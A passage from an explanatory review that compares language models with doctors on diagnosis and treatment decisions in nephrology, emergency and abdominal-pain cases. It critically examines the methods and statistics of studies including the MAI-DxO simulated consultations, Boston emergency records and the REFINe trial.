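3. Connect the new illness with the old one. Nocardiosis is an infection with soil bacteria that mainly affects people with weak immune defences. It often starts in the lungs and can spread to the brain. A doctor who sees a new shadow on a lung scan has to consider that the kidney treatment may have made the infection possible.
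4. Treat both. Reducing the immune-suppressing drugs helps the body fight the infection but may bring the protein loss back. A common antibiotic for nocardiosis, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, can also raise creatinine and potassium. If creatinine then goes up, the doctor must work out whether the drug or the kidney disease is responsible.

"Nephrotic syndrome" and "nocardiosis" are both correct diagnoses for this patient, but neither is enough to treat the patient safely. The models in the study did not adequately adapt their treatment plans when the infection appeared.

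Requiring a model to get every component of a diagnosis right also magnifies differences between models, much as all-or-nothing scoring did in the Boston study. If a diagnosis has three components and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each component right 90% of the time gets the whole diagnosis right 73% of the time, while one that gets each right 80% of the time gets the whole diagnosis right 51% of the time.

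### Nine steps of reasoning, graded by nephrologists

Yano and colleagues, most of them nephrologists at Japanese universities, wanted to see where in a case language models went wrong. Four nephrologists chose ten difficult cases from 104 published reports, using several rounds of voting to reach agreement. They dropped one because they could not get permission to use it. In July 2025, the team gave the remaining nine cases, each in three parts, to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

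| Information supplied | What the model had to write |
|---|---|
| Main complaint and brief first findings | 1. A summary of the problem<br>2. Three possible diagnoses, including any that a doctor must not miss<br>3. Further questions or examinations<br>4. A plan for tests |
| Test results | 5. An interpretation of the results<br>6. The most likely diagnosis now<br>7. A treatment plan |
| Treatment given and its outcome | 8. A plan for monitoring the treatment and its risks<br>9. What to do if the patient gets worse |

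The same four nephrologists graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a reasonable but suboptimal one and 2 for a correct one. The paper does not state the maximum score, but it would be 8 if the four grades were added up. Gemini averaged 7.57, o3 7.39, DeepSeek-R1 7.13 and Llama 6.23.

The models did best at summarising the patient (step 1) and naming the most likely diagnosis after the test results (step 6), averaging 7.50 on each. They did worst on the first list of possible diagnoses (6.56) and the treatment plan (6.58). Yano and colleagues conclude that models "struggle heavily" with the skills needed for planning ahead.

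That description is strong for scores above 80% of the apparent maximum. The best and worst steps differ by less than one point, equivalent to roughly one nephrologist in four giving a 1 instead of a 2. Planning was not uniformly weak either. Gemini averaged 8.00 on step 9, which covers what to do if the patient gets worse and requires more looking ahead than any other step.

If 8 is the maximum score, this average of 8.00 means that every case got full marks and the standard deviation should be zero, but the paper reports 0.88. Either the scale or the measure of spread must differ from what the description suggests, so small differences between models or steps should carry little weight.

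The nephrologists also agreed poorly on the grades. The reliability of their combined scores was 0.36 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a single grader's reliability would be about 0.12. The poor agreement may be partly because the answers were mostly good, which left few differences in quality for the graders to agree on.

Even so, the models' first list of diagnoses was weak, as in Boston, although here they wrote their own answers and earned partial credit. Strict marking alone is therefore less likely to explain the Boston result. The comparison does not show whether the models struggled because they had too little information or because they had to name several conditions, since step 2 asked for three diagnoses and step 6 for one.

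Hindsight may also have affected the grades. The graders had chosen the cases from published reports, so they presumably knew what each patient turned out to have. They might have marked down a first list for omitting that disease even if nothing in the early findings pointed to it. No doctors wrote answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether nephrologists would also find the same two steps hardest.

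### When to take a kidney biopsy

In a kidney biopsy, a doctor uses a needle to remove a small piece of tissue so that a pathologist can identify the disease. It carries a small but significant risk of serious bleeding, and doctors disagree about when that risk is worth taking.

*Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* (Toal, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with 1,181 kidney doctors from 83 countries. Seven questions each described a patient in a sentence and asked whether a biopsy was required, with five possible answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Four more asked for safety limits, such as the highest acceptable blood pressure. The questions were multiple choice but had no answer key, so the researchers used the doctors' most common answer as the standard.

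ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest, matching it on six of the 11 questions. This looks poor until one applies the same standard to the doctors. On average, only 51% of them chose the most common answer to a question, so a randomly chosen participant would match it on about 5.6 of the 11. The two OpenAI models were therefore about as typical as a typical nephrologist. (GPT-4 had some help, since on two of its six matches it gave two answers and the researchers counted the one that fitted.)

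The doctors were most divided over the lowest acceptable level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Only 31.6% chose the most common answer, 90 grams per litre. A model that gave this answer would have counted as agreeing with the doctors, even though more than two-thirds of them did not choose it.

Counting matches also doesn't show whether a model leans towards caution or risk. Toal and colleagues therefore combined the answers into a score from 0 to 44, where a higher score means greater willingness to take a biopsy. The doctors' most common answers added up to 23.

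| Model | Matches out of 11 | Willingness to biopsy, 0–44 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 6 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 22–24 |
| MedLM | 5 | 11 |
| Claude 3 | 4 | 34 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 29 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 23 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Mistral | 0 | no score |

MedLM, a medical model from Google, matched the doctors almost as often as GPT-4 did, but its total was as low as those of the most cautious 1% of doctors. Claude 3's answers favored taking a biopsy more strongly than those of 99% of the doctors. Copilot matched only two of the most common answers, but its total was the same as theirs because its cautious and bold answers cancelled out. Mistral answered none of the seven patient questions.

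The researchers suggest that models agree with doctors more when doctors agree among themselves. They base this on the questions with the strongest and weakest consensus, but one question with about average consensus does not fit the pattern. Just over half the doctors set the limit for the international normalised ratio, a measure of how slowly blood clots, at 1.2, while all eight models would have accepted 1.4 or 1.5.

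The researchers queried the models between March and June 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The variation among the doctors will stay relevant longer, because it limits how closely any model could match them.

### When to start dialysis

In a newer study, *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT as an educational decision-support tool*, Avsar Kucukkurt, Bora and colleagues (2026) used 22 notes about real patients with failing kidneys from a university hospital in Antalya, Turkey. Residents had written the notes in March and April 2026 to ask for a nephrologist's advice. The researchers gave each note to ChatGPT 5.4 once and asked whether the patient needed haemodialysis (dialysis by machine), and why.

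Three senior nephrologists answered the same questions from the notes alone, and their majority view was the main standard. The researchers also looked up what the nephrology fellows, doctors training in the specialty, had actually decided.

| Comparison | Same decision, out of 22 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and senior majority | 15 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT and fellows | 18 | 0.63 |
| Fellows and senior majority | 17 | 0.55 |

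Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. ChatGPT recommended dialysis for 12 patients and the senior majority for nine. With those totals, they would have agreed on about 11 patients by chance, so agreeing on 15 is a modest result.

ChatGPT recommended dialysis for five patients whom most of the senior doctors would not have dialysed. Three of them had lactic acidosis, in which lactic acid builds up and makes the blood too acidic, often because the tissues get too little oxygen. Acidic blood is a recognised reason for dialysis, but doctors often try to restore the blood supply to the tissues first and use dialysis if the patient does not respond. The other two patients had signs of excess fluid, which ChatGPT took as a reason for dialysis, while the senior doctors preferred to continue with drugs and reassess.

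It also missed two patients whom the senior majority would have dialysed for excess fluid. Its mistakes on fluid therefore included both recommending dialysis too readily and failing to recommend it, so greater caution about dialysis would not have corrected them all.

ChatGPT could reach the correct decision but give incomplete reasons for it. For one patient, the senior doctors and the fellow gave four reasons for dialysis: too little urine, excess fluid, acidic blood and dangerously high potassium. ChatGPT also recommended dialysis but omitted the excess fluid. The omission matters because doctors must also decide how much fluid the machine should remove. ChatGPT and the senior majority both chose dialysis for seven patients, and their reasons matched exactly for four of them.

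Avsar Kucukkurt and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT reasons more like a fellow than like a senior nephrologist. The evidence for this is weak, because the fellows and the senior majority disagreed on only five patients, and ChatGPT agreed with the fellows on four of them. If it had been equally likely to agree with either group, a split at least that uneven would occur about 38% of the time.

The choice of patients can also make a model look better than it is. The researchers describe an earlier study in which ChatGPT agreed with nephrologists on every decision to start dialysis. That study included only patients doctors had already selected for dialysis, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done equally well.

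### Agreement with a majority and correctness

In the Marburg study, answers could be judged right or wrong using the KDIGO guideline. There is no comparable rule for deciding whether a particular patient should have a biopsy or start dialysis today. That decision depends on what would happen with and without the procedure, and doctors see only one of those outcomes.

A majority view is still useful evidence. The three senior nephrologists in Antalya independently all agreed on 19 of the 22 patients, and there is a sound medical reason for their caution about lactic acidosis. But they read only the notes, while the fellows also had access to the rest of the clinical information. A fellow who started dialysis against the later majority view may have known something that wasn't in the note.

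Doctors can also share a mistaken habit. A model that copied it would match the majority more often than one that had learned from better evidence, and so would score higher. To find out which decisions were best, researchers would need to track patients' outcomes, ideally in trials that assign patients to different treatments. The biopsy study used fictional patients, and the dialysis study compared decisions without reporting patients' outcomes.

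### What written cases leave out

In a written case, someone has already decided what to ask the patient. In the invented case of the 74-year-old man, trouble passing urine is the clue to the blockage, but a man who comes to hospital because of vomiting might not mention it unless the doctor asks. Yano and colleagues had the models suggest further questions, but every model received the same next part of the case, whatever questions it had suggested.

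A written case also relies on someone having examined the patient. In Antalya, ChatGPT could use a written mention of crackles in the lungs only because a doctor had heard them and judged that they mattered. For the patients with excess fluid, the senior nephrologists preferred to give drugs and reassess, which requires returning to the bedside because a single note cannot show whether the patient is breathing more easily three hours later.

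Missing results make diagnosis harder for models too. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested models on 104 difficult cases from general medicine, giving them the information in stages. Claude 3 Opus named the right diagnosis in 42.2% of cases from the history and physical examination, and in 54.5% once it also had basic laboratory and imaging results. It is an older model, but newer models also depend on the results available. The Antalya team kept the residents' notes in their original wording, which makes its test more realistic than most, but it excluded patients whose records were too incomplete for a decision about dialysis.

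These studies hardly tested what happens when the information is wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that vignettes provide curated information built around a single diagnosis, whereas real clinical data are fragmented and noisy. On a ward, a recorded urine output of 240 mL may mean that the kidneys are failing, or that nobody recorded the urine the patient passed in the bathroom. The Japanese and Turkish researchers told the models to rely only on the facts supplied. This makes the test fair, but a doctor sometimes has to doubt a recorded fact and check it.

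Published cases are also unrepresentative. Doctors tend to write up patients with rare or instructive conditions, and a reader who knows this will look for an unusual diagnosis. Most people with AKI have more ordinary problems, such as dehydration, a severe infection or a drug that harms the kidneys. A model that has learned to treat every case as unusual could do well on published cases but suggest too many rare diseases and too many tests for typical hospital patients.

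## Simulated consultations and real patient records

Several research teams have given doctors and models the same diagnostic tasks under conditions closer to practice than a written case. In a simulated consultation, the doctor or model has to ask for each finding and decide which tests to order. In studies of patient records, both read what nurses and doctors wrote about real people. Recent models have usually done at least as well as the doctors. But the doctors were often at a disadvantage, and in the records studies a nurse or doctor had already seen the patients and decided what to write down.

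### How a simulated consultation works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a consultation simulator that researchers at Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. Whoever is solving the case starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or name a final diagnosis. Naming a diagnosis ends the case, so part of the task is deciding when to stop.

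A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers the solver's requests. It gives a scan result only if the solver has ordered that scan. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret findings.

In the invented case of the 74-year-old man, the solver might at first learn only that he came to hospital after three days of vomiting and diarrhoea. The ibuprofen, the creatinine of 2.1 and the trouble passing urine would stay hidden until the solver asked about them. The solver would find the 900 mL of urine in his bladder only by thinking to check it, for example by asking whether he had difficulty urinating, hearing that he had, and then ordering a bladder scan. In the Boston study, by contrast, models received the next findings regardless of what they had suggested.

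A published case doesn't include the result of every test a solver might request. At first, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a result was missing, but solvers could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but agreed that none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

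Each case also has a running bill. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and tests are charged at a large US health system's 2023 prices. Without the bill, a solver could order every available scan and biopsy to find the diagnosis. The prices, which Nori and colleagues describe as rough, don't account for the pain and risk of a test, but they are the same for every solver.

Another model, the Judge, scores the solver's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the solver found the core disease and treatment would hardly change. For the 74-year-old man, "acute kidney injury" would probably be marked incorrect because it leaves out the cause. Doctors who graded 112 diagnoses themselves disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought it was too strict in four of those.

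### Microsoft's system

Microsoft tested a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on these cases. It makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel debates and then agrees to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

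Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, settled on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, spent $3,431 and reached the wrong diagnosis. With the panel, the system considered early on what poisons a patient could get in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795. The developers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the panel helps.

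Over all 304 cases, o3 was right 78.6% of the time without the panel and 81.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The average bill fell from $7,850 to $4,735, so for this model the panel mainly saved money. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points.

The Microsoft team also tested 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 newest cases, using the same Gatekeeper through a chat window. They made 764 diagnoses, of which 19.9% were correct, at an average cost of $2,963. The best doctor was right in 41% of cases.

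*Science* published a newer version of the study on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The table gives the figures from Park (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article for the South Korean news site iNews24.

| Cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
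|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases, doctors without references | 22% | 83% |
| Difficult journal cases, doctors with textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |
| Cases from US emergency departments | 47% | 80% |

### Whether the comparison was fair

The doctors in the 2025 study could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. In practice, though, almost any doctor with a baffling patient would look something up. In the newer figures, textbooks and web search raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap.

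A more serious objection is that the doctors were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. Sizov (2026) notes this in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Nori and colleagues had acknowledged the point in 2025. They replied that no single doctor could master such a range of diseases, and asked whether a model that covers all of them should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital.

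Both sides have a point, because the right comparison depends on who would use the system. A family doctor in a remote area may have no specialist to ask, so the comparison with generalists is relevant there. A patient in a large hospital would see a specialist, and none of these results shows that MAI-DxO would do better than that specialist.

The journal cases are also as unrepresentative as other published cases. None of the patients turns out to be healthy, so, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, they could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases partly answer this objection. On those, the doctors did 11 points better than on the journal cases with references, and MAI-DxO did three points worse, which narrowed the gap from 47 points to a still wide 33. But according to Park, the data came from emergency admissions, so this set presumably also left out people whom a doctor examined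 and sent home.

The doctors may have lost some marks by rushing. In the 2025 study, they had no time limit but were asked to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The journal's accounts of these cases are several pages long.

Some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished the system, and most of these were published after the tested models' training data ended. Accuracy on them was no lower than on the rest, which is good evidence that the 2025 results do not depend on models having seen the cases in training. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 results, because Sizov reports that the best of them came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the training data of newer models may include more of the cases.

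Sizov adds that much of the improvement comes from these stronger underlying models, and some from the panel. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases. The results are therefore evidence about general-purpose models at least as much as about Microsoft's way of organising them. Microsoft's researchers also designed the test, the system and the comparison with doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

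### OpenAI's o1-preview and hundreds of doctors

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), a team led from Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, ran a wider set of comparisons in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, on five kinds of written task. In one, the model listed the right diagnosis for 78.3% of the 143 published cases and put it first for 52%.

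The researchers also asked the model which tests to order next in 136 of these cases. Two doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% and unhelpful in 1.5%. These results are relevant to the concern that a poor list of possible conditions leads to needless tests, but the model had read a full case presentation before choosing, rather than starting from a few symptoms.

For most of the comparisons with people, the researchers took the doctors' results from earlier studies that had used the same cases.

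| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write up the reasoning behind a diagnosis (share of perfect scores) | 20 | 98% | 35% of attending physicians' answers, 22% of residents' |
| Decide what to do next for a patient (median score) | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnose and justify the diagnosis (median score) | 6 | 97% | 74% |
| Include dangerous conditions in the first list (median share) | 18 | 92% | No significant difference |

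The doctors in the middle two rows could use their usual resources, such as the internet. They scored so far below the model on treatment decisions that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only five cases. The model's lead on the six diagnostic cases just misses statistical significance (p = 0.055). The owners of those six cases have never released them publicly, so o1-preview is very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

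The write-up task probably makes the model look better than it is. It uses a ten-point scale to grade how well someone documents their reasoning, and a language model writes out every step. A doctor may think of the same alternatives but not write them down.

The row on dangerous conditions matters most for safety, because it covers diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, even if they are unlikely, since a delay could kill the patient. The model included most of them at the start of the case, but no more reliably than residents or attending physicians did, though the comparison included only 18 cases. Brodeur and colleagues report this in their results, but their abstract states that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments.

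"Hundreds of physicians" is accurate, but most of them took part in only one task, estimating how likely a disease was before and after a test result. That group of 553 included 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and its estimates varied much more than the model's. Far fewer doctors attempted the diagnostic and treatment cases, and only two took part in the comparison that used hospital records.

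### Emergency records at three points of care

For that comparison, the Boston researchers randomly selected patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess who had come to the emergency department and then been admitted to a general medical ward or an intensive care unit. The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in most detail. The *Science* paper has the final figures, for 76 patients, and drops "superhuman" from the title.

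The researchers copied text from the hospital's records at three moments:

- At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently someone needs a doctor, the record gave the patient's age and sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note.
- After the emergency doctor's assessment, it also held the history, the physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning.
- On admission, it included the ward team's notes with their assessment and plan.

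OpenAI's o1, its GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each read the same unedited notes, written by busy staff, and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians had already worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The team had put all the lists into a common format. When asked whether a person or a model had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of them and the other for 94%.

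A list counted as successful if it contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point of care | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

The model led at every stage, but its lead over the better doctor fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. By admission, the model and both doctors could also read other doctors' assessments in the record.

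The study tested only two doctors, so the comparison depends heavily on which two the researchers picked. Doctor 1 beat Doctor 2 by seven patients at both later stages, which is about the same as the gap between o1 and Doctor 1 after the emergency assessment. A third internist might well have matched o1. Neither doctor was an emergency physician, and neither normally works by listing five diagnoses from notes about a stranger.

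The graders also gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their differences. This disagreement adds noise to everyone's results, but it is unlikely to have favoured one side much, because the graders didn't know which lists came from the model.

Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to see first, who can go home and what to do in the next ten minutes, and they often don't need the exact diagnosis at once. The study didn't test any of these decisions.

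### Older models and real abdominal pain

Paul Hager, Friederike Jungmann and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) came to a much bleaker conclusion in an earlier study of real patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2024. According to the university's press release, *Diagnose-Fähigkeiten von Large Language Models getestet* (2024), they used a US hospital's records of 2,400 patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and received one of four diagnoses.

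The researchers had versions of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, work through each case as a doctor would. A model had to decide, for example, whether to order a blood count, and then use the result in its next decision. None reliably requested all the necessary examinations, and they often did not follow treatment guidelines. On a subset of the cases, four doctors were right 89% of the time and the best model 73%. One model recognised only 13% of the patients with an inflamed gallbladder.

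The models' diagnoses could also change with the order of the findings, or with whether the researchers asked for the "main", "primary" or "final" diagnosis, terms that doctors use more or less interchangeably. The diagnoses became less accurate as the models received more information.

The press release warned that using such models for diagnosis would be grossly negligent, which was reasonable advice about Llama 2. The study did not test the best models of the time, because the rules for the hospital data forbade sending them to commercial systems such as ChatGPT. The Munich researchers also preferred open models, because a hospital can inspect them and decide when to change them. Daniel Rückert, who led the team, thought it quite possible that a better model would soon appear, and the researchers released their test so that others could use it.

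Later results differ most clearly from earlier ones on the effect of extra information. In the Boston emergency records, o1 and GPT-4o, like the doctors, became more accurate as the record grew. But the Boston experiment did not shuffle the order of the findings, so it doesn't show whether newer models are still sensitive to that order. Such sensitivity matters on a ward, where results arrive in whatever order the laboratory finishes them.

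### Surgeons, students and chatbots in Bonn

A German pilot study also examined abdominal pain, using newer models and a less selected group of patients. For *Evaluation of Online Large Language Models as Decision Support*, Henn, Feodorovici and colleagues (2026) wrote short, anonymized case descriptions of 100 real patients at University Hospital Bonn. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, eight specialists in abdominal surgery and 14 final-year medical students to suggest diagnoses and judge whether the cases were urgent. They then compared the answers with each patient's actual diagnosis and whether the patient had needed surgery within 24 hours.

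| Median result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Surgeons | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 44% | 43% | 44% | 39% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 76% | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Urgent patients recognised | 100% | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Non-urgent patients recognised | 53% | 47% | 64% | 44% |

The surgeons' 44% is far below the 89% that doctors achieved in the Munich study, but part of the gap must come from differences between the patients. Every patient in Munich had one of four diseases, while the pain in Bonn could have almost any cause. All the groups in Bonn also named a specific disease more often than one appeared in the final records, presumably because some patients' pain never received a clear explanation. Accuracy figures from different groups of patients are therefore a poor guide to which doctors or models are better.

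GPT-4o and the surgeons named the right disease first equally often, but GPT-4o did better when three guesses counted. The researchers conclude that it also outperformed everyone at judging urgency, because it recognised all 51 urgent patients. The surgeons would typically have missed about seven. But GPT-4o would also have called about 23 of the 49 non-urgent patients urgent, compared with about 18 for the surgeons (last row).

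GPT-4o raised the alarm more readily than the surgeons but was only slightly better at telling the two groups apart. Averaging the last two rows gives 76.5% for GPT-4o and 75% for the surgeons. If the purpose is to decide who sees a surgeon first, a few extra alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a burst appendix, though a department with one operating theatre and a full waiting room might disagree.

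Henn and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of urgent patients who were identified with the share of patients called urgent who actually were. GPT-4o scored 0.79, the surgeons 0.75 and the students 0.68. By this measure, the students did about as well as someone who called all 100 patients urgent would have.

This was a small study at one hospital, and with only eight surgeons, the differences between them and GPT-4o are uncertain. Its strength is that the cases came from private records, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training, as they might have with journal cases. Henn and colleagues point to similar results from Munich, where GPT-4 outperformed resident doctors on emergencies in internal medicine.

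### Whether models can diagnose

On journal cases, emergency records and descriptions of people with abdominal pain, recent models named the right disease at least about as often as doctors who had the same information. These results contradict the claim that models can pass examinations but cannot diagnose. The Munich study found otherwise, but it tested models that were weak even in 2024.

This is consistent with the high failure rate in the *JAMA Network Open* study, which counted a model as failing if it added or left out a single condition. The Boston emergency study counted a list as successful if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close, regardless of the other entries. A list with the correct diagnosis and four poor guesses would pass in the Boston study and almost certainly fail in the *JAMA Network Open* study.

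The emergency records also allow a comparison with doctors, which the *JAMA Network Open* study lacked. Arya Rao attributed the models' weak first lists to how little information there is at the start of a case. In the emergency department, both o1 and the doctors were least accurate at triage, but the doctors' results varied more. o1 diagnosed 11 fewer patients correctly at triage than at admission, while the two doctors diagnosed 18 and 15 fewer. Having little information seems to make diagnosis hard for everyone. DocCheck, a German website for health professionals, notes that o1's lead was largest where uncertainty was greatest, contrary to the expectation that machines do best on clearly defined tasks.

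The two studies used different models and settings, which limits the comparison. The *JAMA Network Open* team switched off optional reasoning, while o1 always reasons before it answers.

It is still uncertain how often models make dangerous mistakes. A model and a doctor can both be right about 80% of patients and still fail on different ones. A hospital might hardly notice a change if both mostly made near misses, but the same accuracy would be unacceptable if the model occasionally overlooked a heart attack that any doctor would recognise. The overall scores don't show how serious the errors are, and the only direct result, on the conditions a doctor must not miss, showed no clear difference.

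### What a patient record omits

A patient record contains the judgments of people who have seen the patient. Even at triage, the Boston text given to o1 included a nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis, and later notes gave the emergency doctor's reasoning. If that doctor had written that they suspected a blood clot in the lung, the model only had to agree. The two comparison doctors had the same help, so the comparison was fair, but the model's 82% at admission measures how well it diagnosed patients whom clinicians had already assessed.

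Like written cases, the notes reflect what their writers thought was worth checking. If the doctor who admitted the 74-year-old man had considered only dehydration, the record might not mention his trouble passing urine and would not include a bladder scan. A model could still suggest a blockage, but with much less evidence. The notes are most likely to lack the clue when the first doctor has missed something, which is when a second opinion is most valuable.

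Simulated consultations avoid some of this, since the solver chooses the questions. But the Gatekeeper is easier to question than most patients, because it answers in clinical language, can draw on everything in the file and doesn't hold back out of embarrassment. In a real consultation, the 74-year-old man might say that his waterworks are fine, because he has got used to going six times a night. A doctor pressing on his lower belly might notice him wince. In the simulation, the solver has to think of requesting that examination, and then receives the finding in words.

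Brodeur and colleagues also note that both the model and the doctors in their study worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can hear how distressed a patient is and look at the scans directly. Working without this information may have hurt the doctors' performance more than the model's, since the model had never had it.

Henn and colleagues cite one trial in which doctors could see and touch the patient. In the eRadaR trial, published in 2022, a diagnostic app in an emergency department was less accurate than an ordinary consultation with a doctor. The app predates ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how accurate current models are.

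## Trials in which doctors or patients use AI

A model that diagnoses well on its own may help much less when a person uses it. In a trial with kidney cases, GPT-5's suggestions raised doctors' accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but the doctors still scored 20 points below GPT-5 alone. Members of the public who asked chatbots about invented symptoms did no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. In Kenya, an AI tool improved clinicians' notes on thousands of real patients but had no clear effect on how the patients fared.

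### Where a correct answer can get lost

Researchers who test a model alone usually give it the whole case and mark its reply. When a person uses the model, its answer helps only if the person types in the details that matter, the model names the right condition, the person recognises it among the other suggestions, and somebody acts on it. Suppose users give enough information 80% of the time, the model is right in 90% of those cases, and users then accept the right answer 60% of the time. The model would lead them to the right diagnosis in about 43% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6). Their final score could be higher because they can also draw on their own knowledge.

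To measure whether a model helps, researchers also need to know how similar people do without it. Doctors who already use AI may be younger or more curious than those who don't, and may save it for their hardest cases, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the model at random. Any other differences between the groups at the start, including in traits nobody measured, are then due to chance, and researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model if it is too large to be due to chance. But randomisation doesn't remove the differences between written cases and real patients, and it doesn't help if the trial measures the wrong thing.

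### Nephrology cases with and without GPT-5

In REFINe (NCT07352475), the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, each participant could work through up to ten vignettes online and give up to three diagnoses for each, according to the registry entry on TrialX. The researchers randomly assigned 53 doctors to a group with AI and 44 to a group without. Doctors in the AI group first entered their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answer once. They could not ask GPT-5 anything, so the trial mainly tested whether doctors recognise a good suggestion.

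Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks trials, listed October 2026 as the expected end of data collection. The results appeared in June, with 97 of the planned 100 participants. The participants, all unpaid volunteers, had completed 556 cases, a little over half the number planned.

Doctors who saw the AI's suggestions listed the right diagnosis among their three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. They put it first 51.5% of the time, compared with 33.0%. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the two groups took about the same time.

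Before seeing any suggestions, however, the AI group had been right only 25.4% of the time, 12 points below the other group on the same task. The doctors in the AI group had less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), and they may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming. If they did put in less effort, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates GPT-5's effect, and the 20-point gap between the groups is the better estimate. But that estimate may be too low if they were less skilled at the task.

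GPT-5 offered the right diagnosis in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Judging from the published percentages, those 93 are about a third of all the AI group's answers. A doctor who copied GPT-5's list every time would have scored 77.1%. But the doctors could not know which lists were right, and some scepticism is useful when a model is wrong. Only one of their 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

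Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that a doctor's ability to recognise and use a correct suggestion may matter more than further gains in the model's accuracy. They propose better interfaces and training, but the trial tested neither. The doctors without AI had no other resources either, so the benefit over normal practice could be smaller than the trial found.

### Fellows assessing patients for a transplant

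Before a patient with failing kidneys receives a kidney from a living donor, doctors must decide whether the operation is safe and what must be done first. A patient who has had cancer may have to wait, an infection may need treatment, and some kidney diseases can return and destroy the new organ. For *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Evaluation* (2026), a team at the ILBS hospital in New Delhi wrote 22 vignettes about such decisions and gave them to 14 nephrology fellows at an Indian transplant centre.

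| Measure | Fellows alone | Fellows with ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts' answers | 68.4% | 86.2% |
| Critical points covered | 63.5% | 82.1% |
| Vignettes with a key omission | 6 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
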